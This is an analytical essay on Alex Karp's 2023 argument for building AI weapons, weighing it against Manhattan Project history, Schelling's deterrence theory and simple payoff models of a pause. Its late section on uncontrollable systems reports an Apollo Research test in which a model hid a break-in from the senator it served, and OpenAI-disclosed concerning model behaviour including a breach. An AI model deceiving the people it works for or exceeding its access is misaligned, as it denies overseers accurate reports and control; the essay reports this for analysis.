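# Alex Karp's 2023 essay on an "Oppenheimer moment" for AI weapons

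## What Karp argued, and how he has restated it since

In "Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons", Alex Karp argued that the United States must build weapons that depend on artificial intelligence, as it once built the atomic bomb, and that proposals to halt AI development are misguided. The New York Times published it as a guest essay on 25 July 2023. Karp is chief executive of Palantir Technologies, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies. He has since expanded the argument into a book and repeated it in interviews, and in 2026 Palantir issued a version in its own name.

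Karp co-founded Palantir, which began in Palo Alto, California, in 2003. According to the author's note in his later book, Karp and Zamiska's *The Technological Republic* (2025), he studied at Haverford College and Stanford Law School and took a doctorate in social theory at Goethe University in Frankfurt. Palantir sells software to governments and private companies. It connects an organisation's separate data systems so that an analyst or officer can search the data and act on it in one place. The main products are Foundry, the data platform; Ontology, which links the data to the things it describes, such as a truck, a supplier or a ship; and AIP, which lets language models work with the linked data. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp bets on Sovereign AI* (2026) put the company's market value at $412.5 billion in early November 2026.

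The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and applies AI to targeting. It is named after Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and applies AI to surveillance imagery. Google declined to renew its contract for the project in 2018 after staff protests, and Palantir took up the work, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*.

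### The summer of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. GPT-4 could solve problems that earlier models could not, and nobody could fully explain how. The same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the training of more capable models. By Karp's count it had more than 33,000 signatures by late July. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, went much further in an essay for Time magazine. He wrote that if anyone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every person and all other life on Earth to die soon afterwards.

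On Friday 21 July, four days before Karp's essay appeared, seven AI companies announced at a White House meeting with President Biden that they would follow broad principles for managing the risks of their technology. Christopher Nolan's film "Oppenheimer", about the physicist who directed the design of the atomic bomb, opened in American cinemas the same day. Karp discusses the White House meeting but does not mention the film, though few readers that week can have missed the allusion in his title. He refers to Yudkowsky only as "one commentator".

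### The essay

Karp begins with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said in a 1947 lecture that the physicists who developed the bomb had "known sin". In 1954, Oppenheimer told a government panel that scientists go ahead with whatever is "technically sweet" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Karp writes that computing has now reached a similar crossroads. People can restrict or even halt the most advanced AI, or they can allow freer experimentation with a technology that may shape international politics this century as nuclear arms did in the last.

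His evidence for the technology's power comes from language models. The largest have a trillion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and even the scientists who build them do not know how or why they work. Karp cites a study of GPT-4 in which Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research and his colleagues reported "sparks of artificial general intelligence", meaning forms of reasoning that seem to approximate human thought. The researchers asked the model how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. More primitive versions had failed. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square, resting the laptop on the eggs, standing the bottle on the laptop and setting the nail on the bottle cap with its point up. Bubeck called this common sense, and the answer does depend on some grasp of which objects are flat and which will break.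 But Karp offers no evidence on whether a model that can solve a puzzle about household objects in words could also find a tank in a satellite photograph or plan a raid.

Karp then grants that the concerns of people who want to slow down are "not unjustified". The risks he names are that software can enable the use of lethal weapons, and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software is dangerous. This is a smaller danger than the one Yudkowsky described in his Time essay, a machine that would escape its makers' control and kill everyone. Karp quotes that essay but never rebuts it.

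Karp nonetheless argues that a halt would be misguided, and he begins by questioning the motives of those who want one. He suggests that some attempts to restrain language models may come from distrust of the public. He says readers should be sceptical when Silicon Valley elites, who for years treated software as humanity's salvation, call for a pause in vital research. He adds that efforts to police chatbots' language may distract from more fundamental risks. None of these points answers the argument for a pause, because people with suspect motives can still be right about a danger.

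Karp supports some regulation. He wants technical barriers and rules, which he calls "moats and guardrails", around the ability of AI programs to connect themselves to other systems, such as electrical grids, air traffic control, and defence and intelligence networks. He also wants systems that help human operators and algorithms work together, so that the machine stays subordinate to its creator. The inclusion of defence networks is surprising, because AI weapons would have to run on them. Karp does not say how far guardrails should restrict AI programs from connecting to those networks.

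In the second half of the essay, Karp turns to power between states. He argues that Americans must not avoid building "sharp tools" for fear that someone may turn the tools against them. Adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about technologies with military uses, he writes, and an arms race has already begun. He blames American reluctance on complacency, the belief after the Cold War that liberal democracy had won for good. In his view, free societies need more than moral appeal to prevail. They also need hard power, meaning force or the threat of it, which he says will be based on software in this century. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who held that the power to hurt is a form of bargaining power.

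Karp complains that many engineers in Silicon Valley will write algorithms to place advertisements but will not write software for the Marines, and he cites protests by employees at Microsoft and Google. He argues that these engineers owe their fortunes to a country that protects them but that they decline to support, and that they should acknowledge the debt.

He discloses only at this point that Palantir "has a stake in this debate". American and allied agencies use its software to select targets, plan missions and carry out satellite reconnaissance. He writes that software has value to these customers only if it can help to eliminate an enemy. He also calls the company's interests and the country's "fundamentally aligned". Karp closes with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to act quickly on an atomic weapon, and asks for equally swift action on AI.

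### The argument in five premises

Without its history and its polemic, the essay comes down to five claims:

1. AI will shape the international politics of this century as nuclear arms shaped those of the last.
2. Peace rests on a credible threat of force, and in this century that force will depend on software.
3. Adversaries will go on developing military AI whatever the United States does.
4. A halt to AI development is therefore misguided, and adversaries will punish hesitation.
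5. Engineers owe their help to the state that made their success possible.

Premise 4 is really a conclusion. If AI determines who holds power, and if the threat of force keeps the peace, then a country that stops while its rivals continue gives up its means of deterring them, which is to make them expect to lose more from an attack than they would gain. Premise 5 adds a moral claim about who has to do the work. A reader could accept Karp's whole argument about deterrence and still think that an engineer may refuse to build weapons. A reader could also accept that engineers have a duty to their country but think that it needs something else from them.

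Karp words some of these claims more cautiously than the list suggests. He writes that a credible threat is "often" the foundation of effective negotiation, and that the preconditions for a durable peace "often" come only from a credible threat of war. He says only that AI has the potential to shape the century. But he states without qualification that adversaries "will proceed."

The step to premise 4 also has a gap. The open letter asked laboratories to pause training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, while Karp's warning about adversaries concerns technologies with military applications. These overlap, but a government could pause frontier training and keep buying military technology, since software that sorts drone footage does not require a successor to GPT-4. To conclude that pausing frontier models is foolish because falling behind in weapons is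 dangerous, Karp also needs to show that the weapons that matter will run on such models. He assumes this in the 2023 essay but never argues for it there.

The essay has "A.I. Weapons" in its title but contains very little about weapons. Karp specifies no weapon, budget or degree of autonomy. He never defines the phrase, which can cover any weapon that depends on AI, as well as any AI-dependent software that selects targets or directs force. That is a much wider class than autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The closest thing to a concrete example is in the description of Palantir's own products, which includes software that suggests targets to an officer. Such software is an AI weapon in the wider sense but not an autonomous weapon. Karp also names no rival in the arms race. He does not mention China, and he mentions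 Russia as a country where Palantir never did business. He does not consider arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons between adversaries, so the only halt he weighs is one that the United States makes alone.

### The book and the "new Manhattan Project"

Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, published *The Technological Republic* on 18 February 2025. The part that deals most directly with AI and war, "The Software Century", takes up about fifty of the book's roughly 220 pages and includes the chapters "Sparks of Intelligence" and "End of the Atomic Age". The other three parts cover American culture, the habits of good engineering companies and the need for a shared national purpose.

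The book supports premise 5 with some history. In the essay, Karp had simply asserted that the nation made Silicon Valley's rise possible. Karp and Zamiska point out that Fairchild, a pioneer of the semiconductor industry, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s, and that for a time after the Second World War factories in Santa Clara County, California, produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. They also broaden the duty, arguing that engineers have an "affirmative obligation" to take part in the nation's defence and to help articulate what the country is and what it stands for.

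Karp and Zamiska make the military argument most sharply in an excerpt they adapted for The Free Press, an American online magazine, in the week of publication. They write that the United States and its allies should commit "without delay" to a new Manhattan Project, by which they do not mean spending on nuclear technology. They argue that the atomic age is ending, that AI will drive the decisive wars of the future, and that aircraft carriers and fighter jets will become accessories to software. This is a bolder form of premise 1, because in 2023 Karp only compared AI to the bomb in importance, and by 2025 he was presenting it as the bomb's successor as the deterrent of the century.

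The excerpt adds some details that the essay left out. Karp and Zamiska now name a weapon, swarms of drones that they say will soon be able to target and kill an adversary at a fraction of the cost of conventional arms. They also point out that the Department of Defense requested $1.8 billion for AI capabilities in 2024, 0.2 per cent of a proposed defence budget of $886 billion. They call this far from sufficient but do not say what sum would be enough or what it should buy. A small share alone cannot establish a shortfall, because software is cheap next to ships. They remain vague on autonomy, writing of "increasingly autonomous weapons" without indicating which decisions a person should keep.

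The excerpt omits Karp's 2023 admission that fears of AI are not unjustified and his proposal for guardrails. These omissions may simply reflect what was selected, since Karp and Zamiska do call AI a plausible challenge to the human species for "creative supremacy" in the book's preface. But the framing has changed. In 2023, Karp presented the development of AI as a choice that people would "again have to" make. In the Free Press version, he and Zamiska write that the question is no longer whether anyone will build a new generation of autonomous weapons, only whether America will do what is needed to preserve peace.

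### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Karp told Axios, in *Alex Karp unplugged*, that AI could lead to dysfunction and even violence at home if its benefits did not reach workers at all levels. This concern did not soften his military argument, and in the same interview he warned of the consequences of the United States losing.

Palantir, a large military contractor, adopted Karp's argument as its own public position in April 2026, in a 22-point post on X that drew on the book. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the post had 32 million views within days. It repeats the 2023 line that adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates", and it again describes the atomic age as ending and an era of deterrence built on AI as beginning. Its demands extend well beyond software engineers. Palantir wrote that Silicon Valley owes the country a "moral debt", but also that the United States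 should consider moving away from an all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of war. The company applied the case for hard power to allies too, calling the disarmament of Germany after 1945 an overcorrection and arguing that Japan's pacifism had outlived its purpose. Most of the criticism was about the post's claim that some cultures have proved "regressive and harmful", which is not part of the argument about weapons.

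American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, according to *Alex Karp Is Not Your Friend* (Dardari, 2026), an article for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to the company. Discussing the war on CNBC in June, Karp said that Maven takes large language models and "makes them actually lethal and useful on the battlefield", according to *Alex Karp* (2026), a profile on a website that collects interviews with executives. The remark partly fills the gap in the 2023 essay, because it connects general-purpose models with weapons. It does not settle how much a more capable model adds to such a system, and a pause would have delayed only the more capable models. Karp also spoke of giving American troops a "massively unfair advantage", a phrase that is more about winning a war than preventing one.

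Karp returned to prevention in the autumn, as a guest on "The Builders", a podcast by the biographer Walter Isaacson, who had praised *The Technological Republic* on its jacket as a "rallying cry". The series began on 14 October 2026, according to Podnews' *Walter Isaacson's New Podcast, The Builders, Launches With Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* (2026). RT en Español's *CEO de Palantir* (2026), published on 10 November, reports Karp's remarks. RT is a Russian state broadcaster with an interest in how an American military supplier looks, and it printed his words in Spanish translation, so paraphrasing them is safer than quoting them. Karp said any period of history shows that people who oppose war must want a strong army. He called the belief that a weaker army brings more peace a fantasy, held by fools or by people who in fact want war. He also said that if Americans did not build AI for the battlefield,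 their adversaries would crush them.

If the translation is accurate, Karp's restatement of premise 2 omits the "often" he used in 2023. But RT paraphrases premise 3 as a conditional claim that the United States cannot give up these technologies while its adversaries continue to develop them. Read literally, that allows for a halt in which the adversaries also stop, a possibility Karp did not discuss in the original essay.

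## The atomic bomb as a model for AI weapons

Karp makes three claims in comparing AI with the atomic bomb: that AI will matter as much to international politics as the bomb did, that its makers face the same moral choice as the physicists, and that the United States should respond as it did then, with the state and its best scientists working together quickly. A reader can accept one and reject the others. The steam engine, for example, changed the balance of power between states although no government ran a programme to invent it.

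Karp asked for "swift action" in 2023, and by 2025 he and Zamiska had gone further and wanted a new Manhattan Project. The original employed more than 150,000 people and cost two billion dollars, or about $27 billion in 2016 money, according to Preston (2016).

### Germany and the decision to build

Karp closes his essay with Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and writes that the bomb's "raw power and strategic potential" prompted it. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, Einstein (1939) was more tentative about the bomb and more worried about Germany than Karp's account suggests. He called powerful new bombs "conceivable", though much less certain than a chain reaction, and thought they might be too heavy to carry by air. He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American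 uranium research. The refugee physicists Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller had persuaded Einstein to write because they feared a German bomb.

Einstein's requests were small. He wanted Roosevelt to appoint a trusted person, perhaps unofficially, to keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for university laboratories, from private donors if necessary. The Manhattan Project did not begin until 1942.

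Karp never mentions Germany. This is odd, because a dangerous rival working on the same weapon would have helped his case. But mentioning Germany would also have raised the question of what the Americans did when they learned it was far behind. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission* confirms that for most of the war the Manhattan Project's leaders firmly believed they were in a race. In 1943 the United States set up an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out how much progress the Germans had made. By 1944 the evidence was clear that they had done only preliminary research, according to the Nuclear Museum. Germany had studied uranium as a source of energy but had never started a programme to build a bomb.

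The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds late in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The introduction to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist who did. The news about Germany does not seem to have spread widely. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the war in Europe.

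Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security hearing that work at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, sped up after Germany surrendered (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002). He had suggested design changes that would have used the scarce nuclear material more efficiently, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, rejected them because they would have caused a delay. The aim by then was to have the bomb ready before the war with Japan ended. None of this makes the fear of 1939 unreasonable. But the programme began as insurance against Germany, and Oppenheimer's account gives no sign that anyone in charge saw Germany's defeat as a reason to slow down, so anyone who proposes to repeat the programme should specify what would end it.

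The same testimony weakens the moral parallel. Karp writes that people will "again have to choose" whether to proceed, implying that the physicists had once weighed the matter. Oppenheimer told the hearing that he did not think anybody had opposed making the bomb. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, admitted there that he had paid little attention to the moral question until the bomb fell on Japan, or perhaps shortly before. People who work on AI are having the argument much earlier. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) told an audience full of AI workers that those who fear the technology and build it anyway are in a position like that of the Manhattan Project's scientists. The comparison is useful on this point, though it does not settle what they should choose.

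### The Franck Report

The seven Chicago scientists did try to make the use of the bomb a matter of choice. Their committee, led by the physicist James Franck, included Szilard, who had helped write the letter that Karp cites. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first show the weapon to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement on nuclear weapons would need.

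The Franck Report also concluded that the United States could not protect itself by staying ahead. Secrecy would fail because scientists in Britain, France and the Soviet Union already knew the basic physics. Controlling uranium would fail too, because the Soviet Union was so large that it almost certainly had its own. American industry could produce more and better bombs, but these would not prevent a sudden attack by an enemy with fewer. Szilard's example in 1939 therefore supports Karp's argument for speed, but the report he signed in 1945 opposes the argument for superiority.

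Oppenheimer sat with Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton on a panel that advised the government on the bomb's use. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he and the other members disagreed with the Franck Report and concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. He later conceded that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan. Critics who cite Oppenheimer against building or using weapons need to account for this record.

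### Oppenheimer after Hiroshima

After the war Oppenheimer worked for international control of atomic energy. He was the main drafter of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, published in March 1946, which proposed that an international agency take over the nuclear activities dangerous to other countries and leave the rest to governments and private researchers. *J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Pais and Crease, 2006) calls 1946 the high point of his political contributions. The United States took a revised plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union opposed it. In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb.

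The following month the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion in a form of hydrogen. The advisers expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, with no upper limit except what an aircraft or ship could carry. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against the effort. He and five others wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that building it would not deter the Soviets, because American atomic bombs could already inflict comparable punishment. The committee did not oppose arms in general, and in the same report it called for more nuclear material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield.

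Truman overruled the committee in January 1950, and in 1951 Teller and others found a much better design for the hydrogen bomb. Karp quotes Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet" as evidence of his "bias toward action and inquiry". The quotation is accurate, and Oppenheimer applied the remark to the atomic bomb as well. But at the hearing he was explaining why the committee might have advised differently in 1949 if it had known of the 1951 design. His subject was how people stopped objecting to the hydrogen bomb once there was a good design. He said later in the hearing that the only problems left by then were the military, political and humane ones of what to do with it.

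Some of the testimony supports Karp's argument. Oppenheimer said that if it had known what was learned later, the committee would probably have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended going ahead "full steam". He still believed the world would have been somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided the weapon.

Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the United Nations' disarmament research institute, criticises Karp's use of this history in *How to deal with military AI's Oppenheimer moment*, an article for the British policy institute Chatham House. Afina (2023) objects that Karp fails to mention Oppenheimer's deep concerns about starting a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. That is correct, but Karp does report that Oppenheimer's feelings changed after Hiroshima, and he quotes the remark that physicists "have known sin". He omits the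 plan of 1946 and the advice of 1949. The omission matters because Oppenheimer could regret building the bomb even if he was right to build it, so his remorse does not count against Karp's policy. International control was a different policy, and it came from Oppenheimer himself, whom Karp names in his title. Karp also reports that Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, but does not add that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the matters he had to answer for.

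Two days after Karp's essay, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts drew the opposite lesson from Oppenheimer's life in Scientific American. *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger* (Markey, 2023) does not mention Karp or Palantir, so it is not a reply. Markey writes that the United States ignored Oppenheimer's warnings and "fired the starting gun" in the arms race. He argues that it should now regulate AI, work with adversaries as well as allies, and ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. He is right that Washington rejected Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb, but "ignored" is too strong for 1946, when American officials proposed international control and could not get Soviet agreement.

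### Schelling's two conditions

Karp draws on Thomas Schelling for his second premise, that peace rests on a credible threat of force. From *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he quotes Schelling's remark that violence must be anticipated if it is to coerce, followed by "The power to hurt is bargaining power." He omits the sentence between them, in which Schelling adds that the violence "has to be avoidable by accommodation".

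Suppose one country threatens to sink a second country's fleet if the second country invades an island. The threat works only if the second country believes that its ships will be attacked if it invades and safe if it doesn't. If it expects to lose them anyway, it gains nothing by holding back and may strike first. Schelling therefore holds that a threat needs a matching assurance. He writes that the prospect of certain death may stun an opponent, but "it gives him no choice".

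Karp has met this condition only in part. In remarks at the Reagan Foundation after the 2024 election, he linked punishment to particular acts, such as taking Americans hostage. But he also said that adversaries should "wake up scared and go to bed scared", which gives them no way to end the fear by changing their behaviour. *The Fables of Weapons Dealers*, a *Current Affairs* reply to those remarks that also criticises the 2023 essay in a footnote, argues that frightened states can become more aggressive. It says Iran would want nuclear weapons mainly to deter an American invasion, yet each step towards them brings new American threats. It also cites Cuba, where the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles partly because the United States had threatened to invade. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another,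 which then arms in response.

Schelling also distinguishes the power to hurt from brute force, which takes or holds something whether or not the opponent agrees. Karp quotes him on the power to hurt, but the uses Karp lists for Palantir's software, such as selecting targets and planning missions, mostly make brute force more efficient. Such software can still deter, since a country that expects its invasion to fail has a reason not to start one. The bomb deters differently, through the threat of terrible damage even to a side that is winning.

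Deterrence also requires the adversary to know about the capability. After Hiroshima, no government needed persuading that the bomb worked. Karp describes the powers of the newest AI as "far less visible but equally significant" compared with the bomb's. He means this as a reason to hurry, but lower visibility also makes deterrence harder.

A swarm of drones can meet the condition fairly well. A government can fly it at an exercise in front of foreign observers, who can count the aircraft and watch them manoeuvre together. They cannot see how well the software would find targets under jamming, or how often it would mistake a bus for a troop carrier, but they see enough to worry. A secret method of breaking into a power grid is harder to use as a threat. A convincing description would let the other side repair the weakness, while a vague warning may sound like a bluff. The method may therefore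 be most useful as a surprise in war, when it is too late to deter. The owner could demonstrate it by causing a small blackout, though that would already be an attack. Schelling notes that states often communicate their power to hurt in this way, by using some of it.

Better software does not communicate intentions either. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, another chapter of the same book, that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions. An adversary may believe that American drones work and still doubt that a president would send them.

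### Bomb and software compared

| | Atomic bomb | AI weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Enriched uranium or plutonium, which require large special plants | Chips, data and electricity, which civilian industry also uses |
| Cost | About $2 billion for the Manhattan Project | From little, for software on a cheap drone, to billions for a frontier model and its computers |
| Copying | A rival with the design still needs the nuclear material | A rival with a trained model's files and suitable computers can run it |
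| Civilian use | Reactors share some materials and methods, but the bomb has no ordinary civilian use | The same chips, and often the same models, serve offices, hospitals and armies |
| Visibility | Explosions reveal that the weapon works | Observers can see drones but not the quality of their software; cyber tools stay hidden |
| Damage from one use | Several square miles of a city | Usually one target, unless many weapons act together or an attack disables a shared system |

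The civilian uses of AI support Karp's claim about its importance, though for a reason he hardly discusses. A technology used in every industry may change the balance of power through wealth and science as much as through weapons. In that respect AI is more like the steam engine than the atomic bomb, so a secret laboratory like Los Alamos is a poor model for developing it.

The last row of the table matters most for deterrence. The General Advisory Committee could argue in 1949 that the United States did not need the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviets built one, because existing atomic bombs would still inflict unacceptable damage. A nuclear state can deter an opponent even when its weapons are less advanced. But an army that relies on finding targets faster than its opponent loses its advantage when the opponent catches up. Schelling makes the general point that opposing strengths may cancel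 each other, while pain and grief do not. AI weapons can therefore keep the peace in this way only if the United States maintains its lead. Karp seems to accept this for his own products. He said at the Reagan Foundation, "We cannot have parity."

### How long a lead lasts

The American lead in atomic weapons was short. Franck and colleagues estimated in June 1945 that other nations might overcome the head start in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Even while the American monopoly lasted, the Soviet Union did not accept the American plan for international control.

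Hartung (2025), in *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy—They're Bloodthirsty*, uses this history against Karp. William Hartung, who studies the arms industry, was writing about Karp and Zamiska's book in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine. He asks how the United States and its allies could "retain exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI, as the book demands. He points out that nine countries now have nuclear weapons and that China has the money and the talent to compete in AI. He also lists earlier technologies that were supposed to bring dominance but disappointed, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to Ronald Reagan's missile shield.

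The nuclear example may make Karp's position look stronger than it is. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, to eight more countries in eighty years, partly because bomb material is hard to make. Rivals face no such bottleneck once a trained model has been leaked, stolen or published, although they still need chips to run it on a large scale. Karp could answer that a lead in software need not depend on a single secret. If the leader keeps improving, its rivals can copy last year's system and remain a year behind. The leader would then have an advantage without exclusive control, but its military value would depend on whether a year's difference decided battles, which Karp has not shown.

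His broader reply to critics of the arms race is that the great powers have not fought one another since 1945. This peace is real, and it is the best evidence for his second premise. Hartung answers that the world has avoided a devastating nuclear war "as much thanks to luck as design", and Markey mentions numerous close calls. Nielsen adds that eighty years is less than a human lifetime and far too short to prove that the threat of mutual destruction keeps the peace. Deterrence may have helped prevent a great-power war, but the absence of one cannot by itself show how much.

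Even if the bomb deserves most of the credit for keeping the peace, that does not show that AI weapons would do the same. Every government knew that a few surviving bombs could destroy its largest cities, and no AI weapon that Karp describes poses such a clear threat. Karp and Zamiska say that the atomic age is ending, but Afina counts more than 12,000 nuclear warheads still in existence. Any deterrence from AI weapons will operate alongside those warheads, making it even harder to tell which weapons are keeping the peace.

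## Whether a halt would only help adversaries

Karp's third and fourth premises are that adversaries will keep developing military AI whatever the United States does, and that a halt is therefore misguided. "Halt" can mean pausing the training of frontier models or declining to build AI weapons, and a person can support one without the other. For example, a pacifist may accept the training of ever larger models as long as no army uses them, while a general may want drones that recognise tanks but still fear what the next frontier model will do.

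### What the pause letter asked for

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter was not binding, and it does not mention weapons. It also said that it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general, and that research should turn to making existing systems safer and more accurate.

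The letter also addressed its request to people outside the United States. One of the listed signatories, Yi Zeng, worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. But the letter has no plan for getting a foreign laboratory to join if it refused, and Karp's objection is strongest on this point.

The Future of Life Institute answered that objection a week later in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), saying that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That is plausible, but the institute also conceded that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause long enough to complete them would also give rivals more time to catch up.

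Karp had rejected the letter before he wrote his essay. In a BBC radio interview in June 2023, he said that the people calling for a pause had no real products, according to Times News' *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Opposes Call on AI Pause* (2023). He was wrong about at least two signatories, Elon Musk of Tesla and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made a popular image generator. He also said that a pause could help adversaries.

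### A worked example

Two rival countries each decide whether to build a powerful AI system or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one country's payoffs, which are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Country builds | 4 | 2 |

A country that builds AI weapons gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival builds. Building is better in both cases, which is a simplified form of Karp's argument. But if both countries build, they get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

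Suppose the system endangers the country that builds it, and this cuts the payoff for building alone from 4 to 2.5. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 2p. Building is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p. Holding back is better when p is greater than two thirds.

Karp's statement that adversaries "will proceed" amounts to setting p, the chance that the rival holds back, at zero. At that value, building is still the better choice. To justify a halt using these numbers, its advocates have to show both that the technology is dangerous and that the rival is likely to hold back.

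Verification helps with the second task and can also change the choice each country faces. If each can see the other start to build and can respond at once, neither can expect to build alone for long. The realistic outcomes are then that both hold back and get 3 each, or both build and get 2 each, so restraint is the better choice even with the original payoffs.

### A system its makers cannot control

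Many people who work on AI safety answer the race argument by saying that being first does not protect a country from a system it cannot control. The Future of Life Institute wrote that nobody "wins" by developing systems that are "unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". Its later summary of *Control Inversion*, a study by the institute's Anthony Aguirre, contains the stronger claim that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it".

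If AI systems can have aims of their own, the comparison with the atomic bomb fails at an important point. A bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, so its power belongs to whoever has it, but a country that builds such an AI system may never get to use the power it has created.

Jeremy Ashkenas, graphics director of the New York Times opinion section, drew a different nuclear parallel when he introduced Karp's essay to newsletter readers on the day it appeared. In *Not everyone is against A.I. weapons research*, Ashkenas (2023) recalled Edward Teller's worry that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead, but nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI system that improves its own design.

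The payoffs change again if a runaway system would hurt both countries. Suppose each system lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5, whoever builds it. Building alone still brings 2.5, against 3 for mutual restraint. But if both build, each gets 2 minus 3, or −1, while a country that holds back as its rival builds gets 1 minus 1.5, or −0.5. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does. This result depends on the second system adding as much danger as the first. If a single runaway system would do all the damage, the threshold of two thirds applies again.

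One experiment bears on how likely a loss of control is. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, described it in a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council, a research body on ethics in international affairs. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, told a model that it was screening email for a US senator. Hackers then sent a message threatening to publish the senator's correspondence if the senator learned of their break-in. With suitable prompting, the model hid the break-in from the senator.

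That was a staged test, but real incidents have occurred since. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models over the previous six months, according to Tech Times UK's *How Can They Tell Me Not to Wear a Condom?* (2026). One of its research models had also been involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents fall far short of the catastrophe the institute fears, but they show that a leading developer cannot reliably predict what its own systems will do.

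The reply is much weaker when applied to most AI weapons. A drone that picks the wrong target may kill civilians, but it will not escape its makers and seize power. Scharre similarly said he worried more about the safety of the most capable models than about autonomous weapons.

### Karp's guardrails

The guardrails that Karp proposed in 2023 would limit the ability of AI programs to "autonomously integrate" with critical systems, including defence networks. If "autonomously" means only that a program may not connect itself, officers may still connect it, and software that suggests targets for a person to approve would comply.

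The rule seems harder to reconcile with the weapons Karp has since asked for. He told the New York Times in August 2024 that the Pentagon should continue developing autonomous weapons at full speed, Fortune reported. A swarm that keeps fighting after the enemy jams its radio link must share data and choose targets without human approval. Engineers could still confine it to one network, one area and a few hours of flight. Karp has not said whether he has such limits in mind.

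Competition would also make the limits harder to keep. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that only AI-enabled defences could counter an attack by 10,000 drones, because people react too slowly. On that view, a country that insists on human approval loses to one that does not. Scharre warned that such rules may not survive a war, giving the example of unrestricted submarine warfare. The practice caused much soul-searching after the First World War, but the United States adopted it against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

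Karp's warning that "hesitation" will be punished is also an argument against the guardrails he proposes. If guardrails slow the development of American weapons, adversaries can gain by omitting them. Karp must think the added safety is worth the delay. The pause letter's signatories made the same kind of judgement, but he disagrees with them about how large the danger is and how much delay it justifies.

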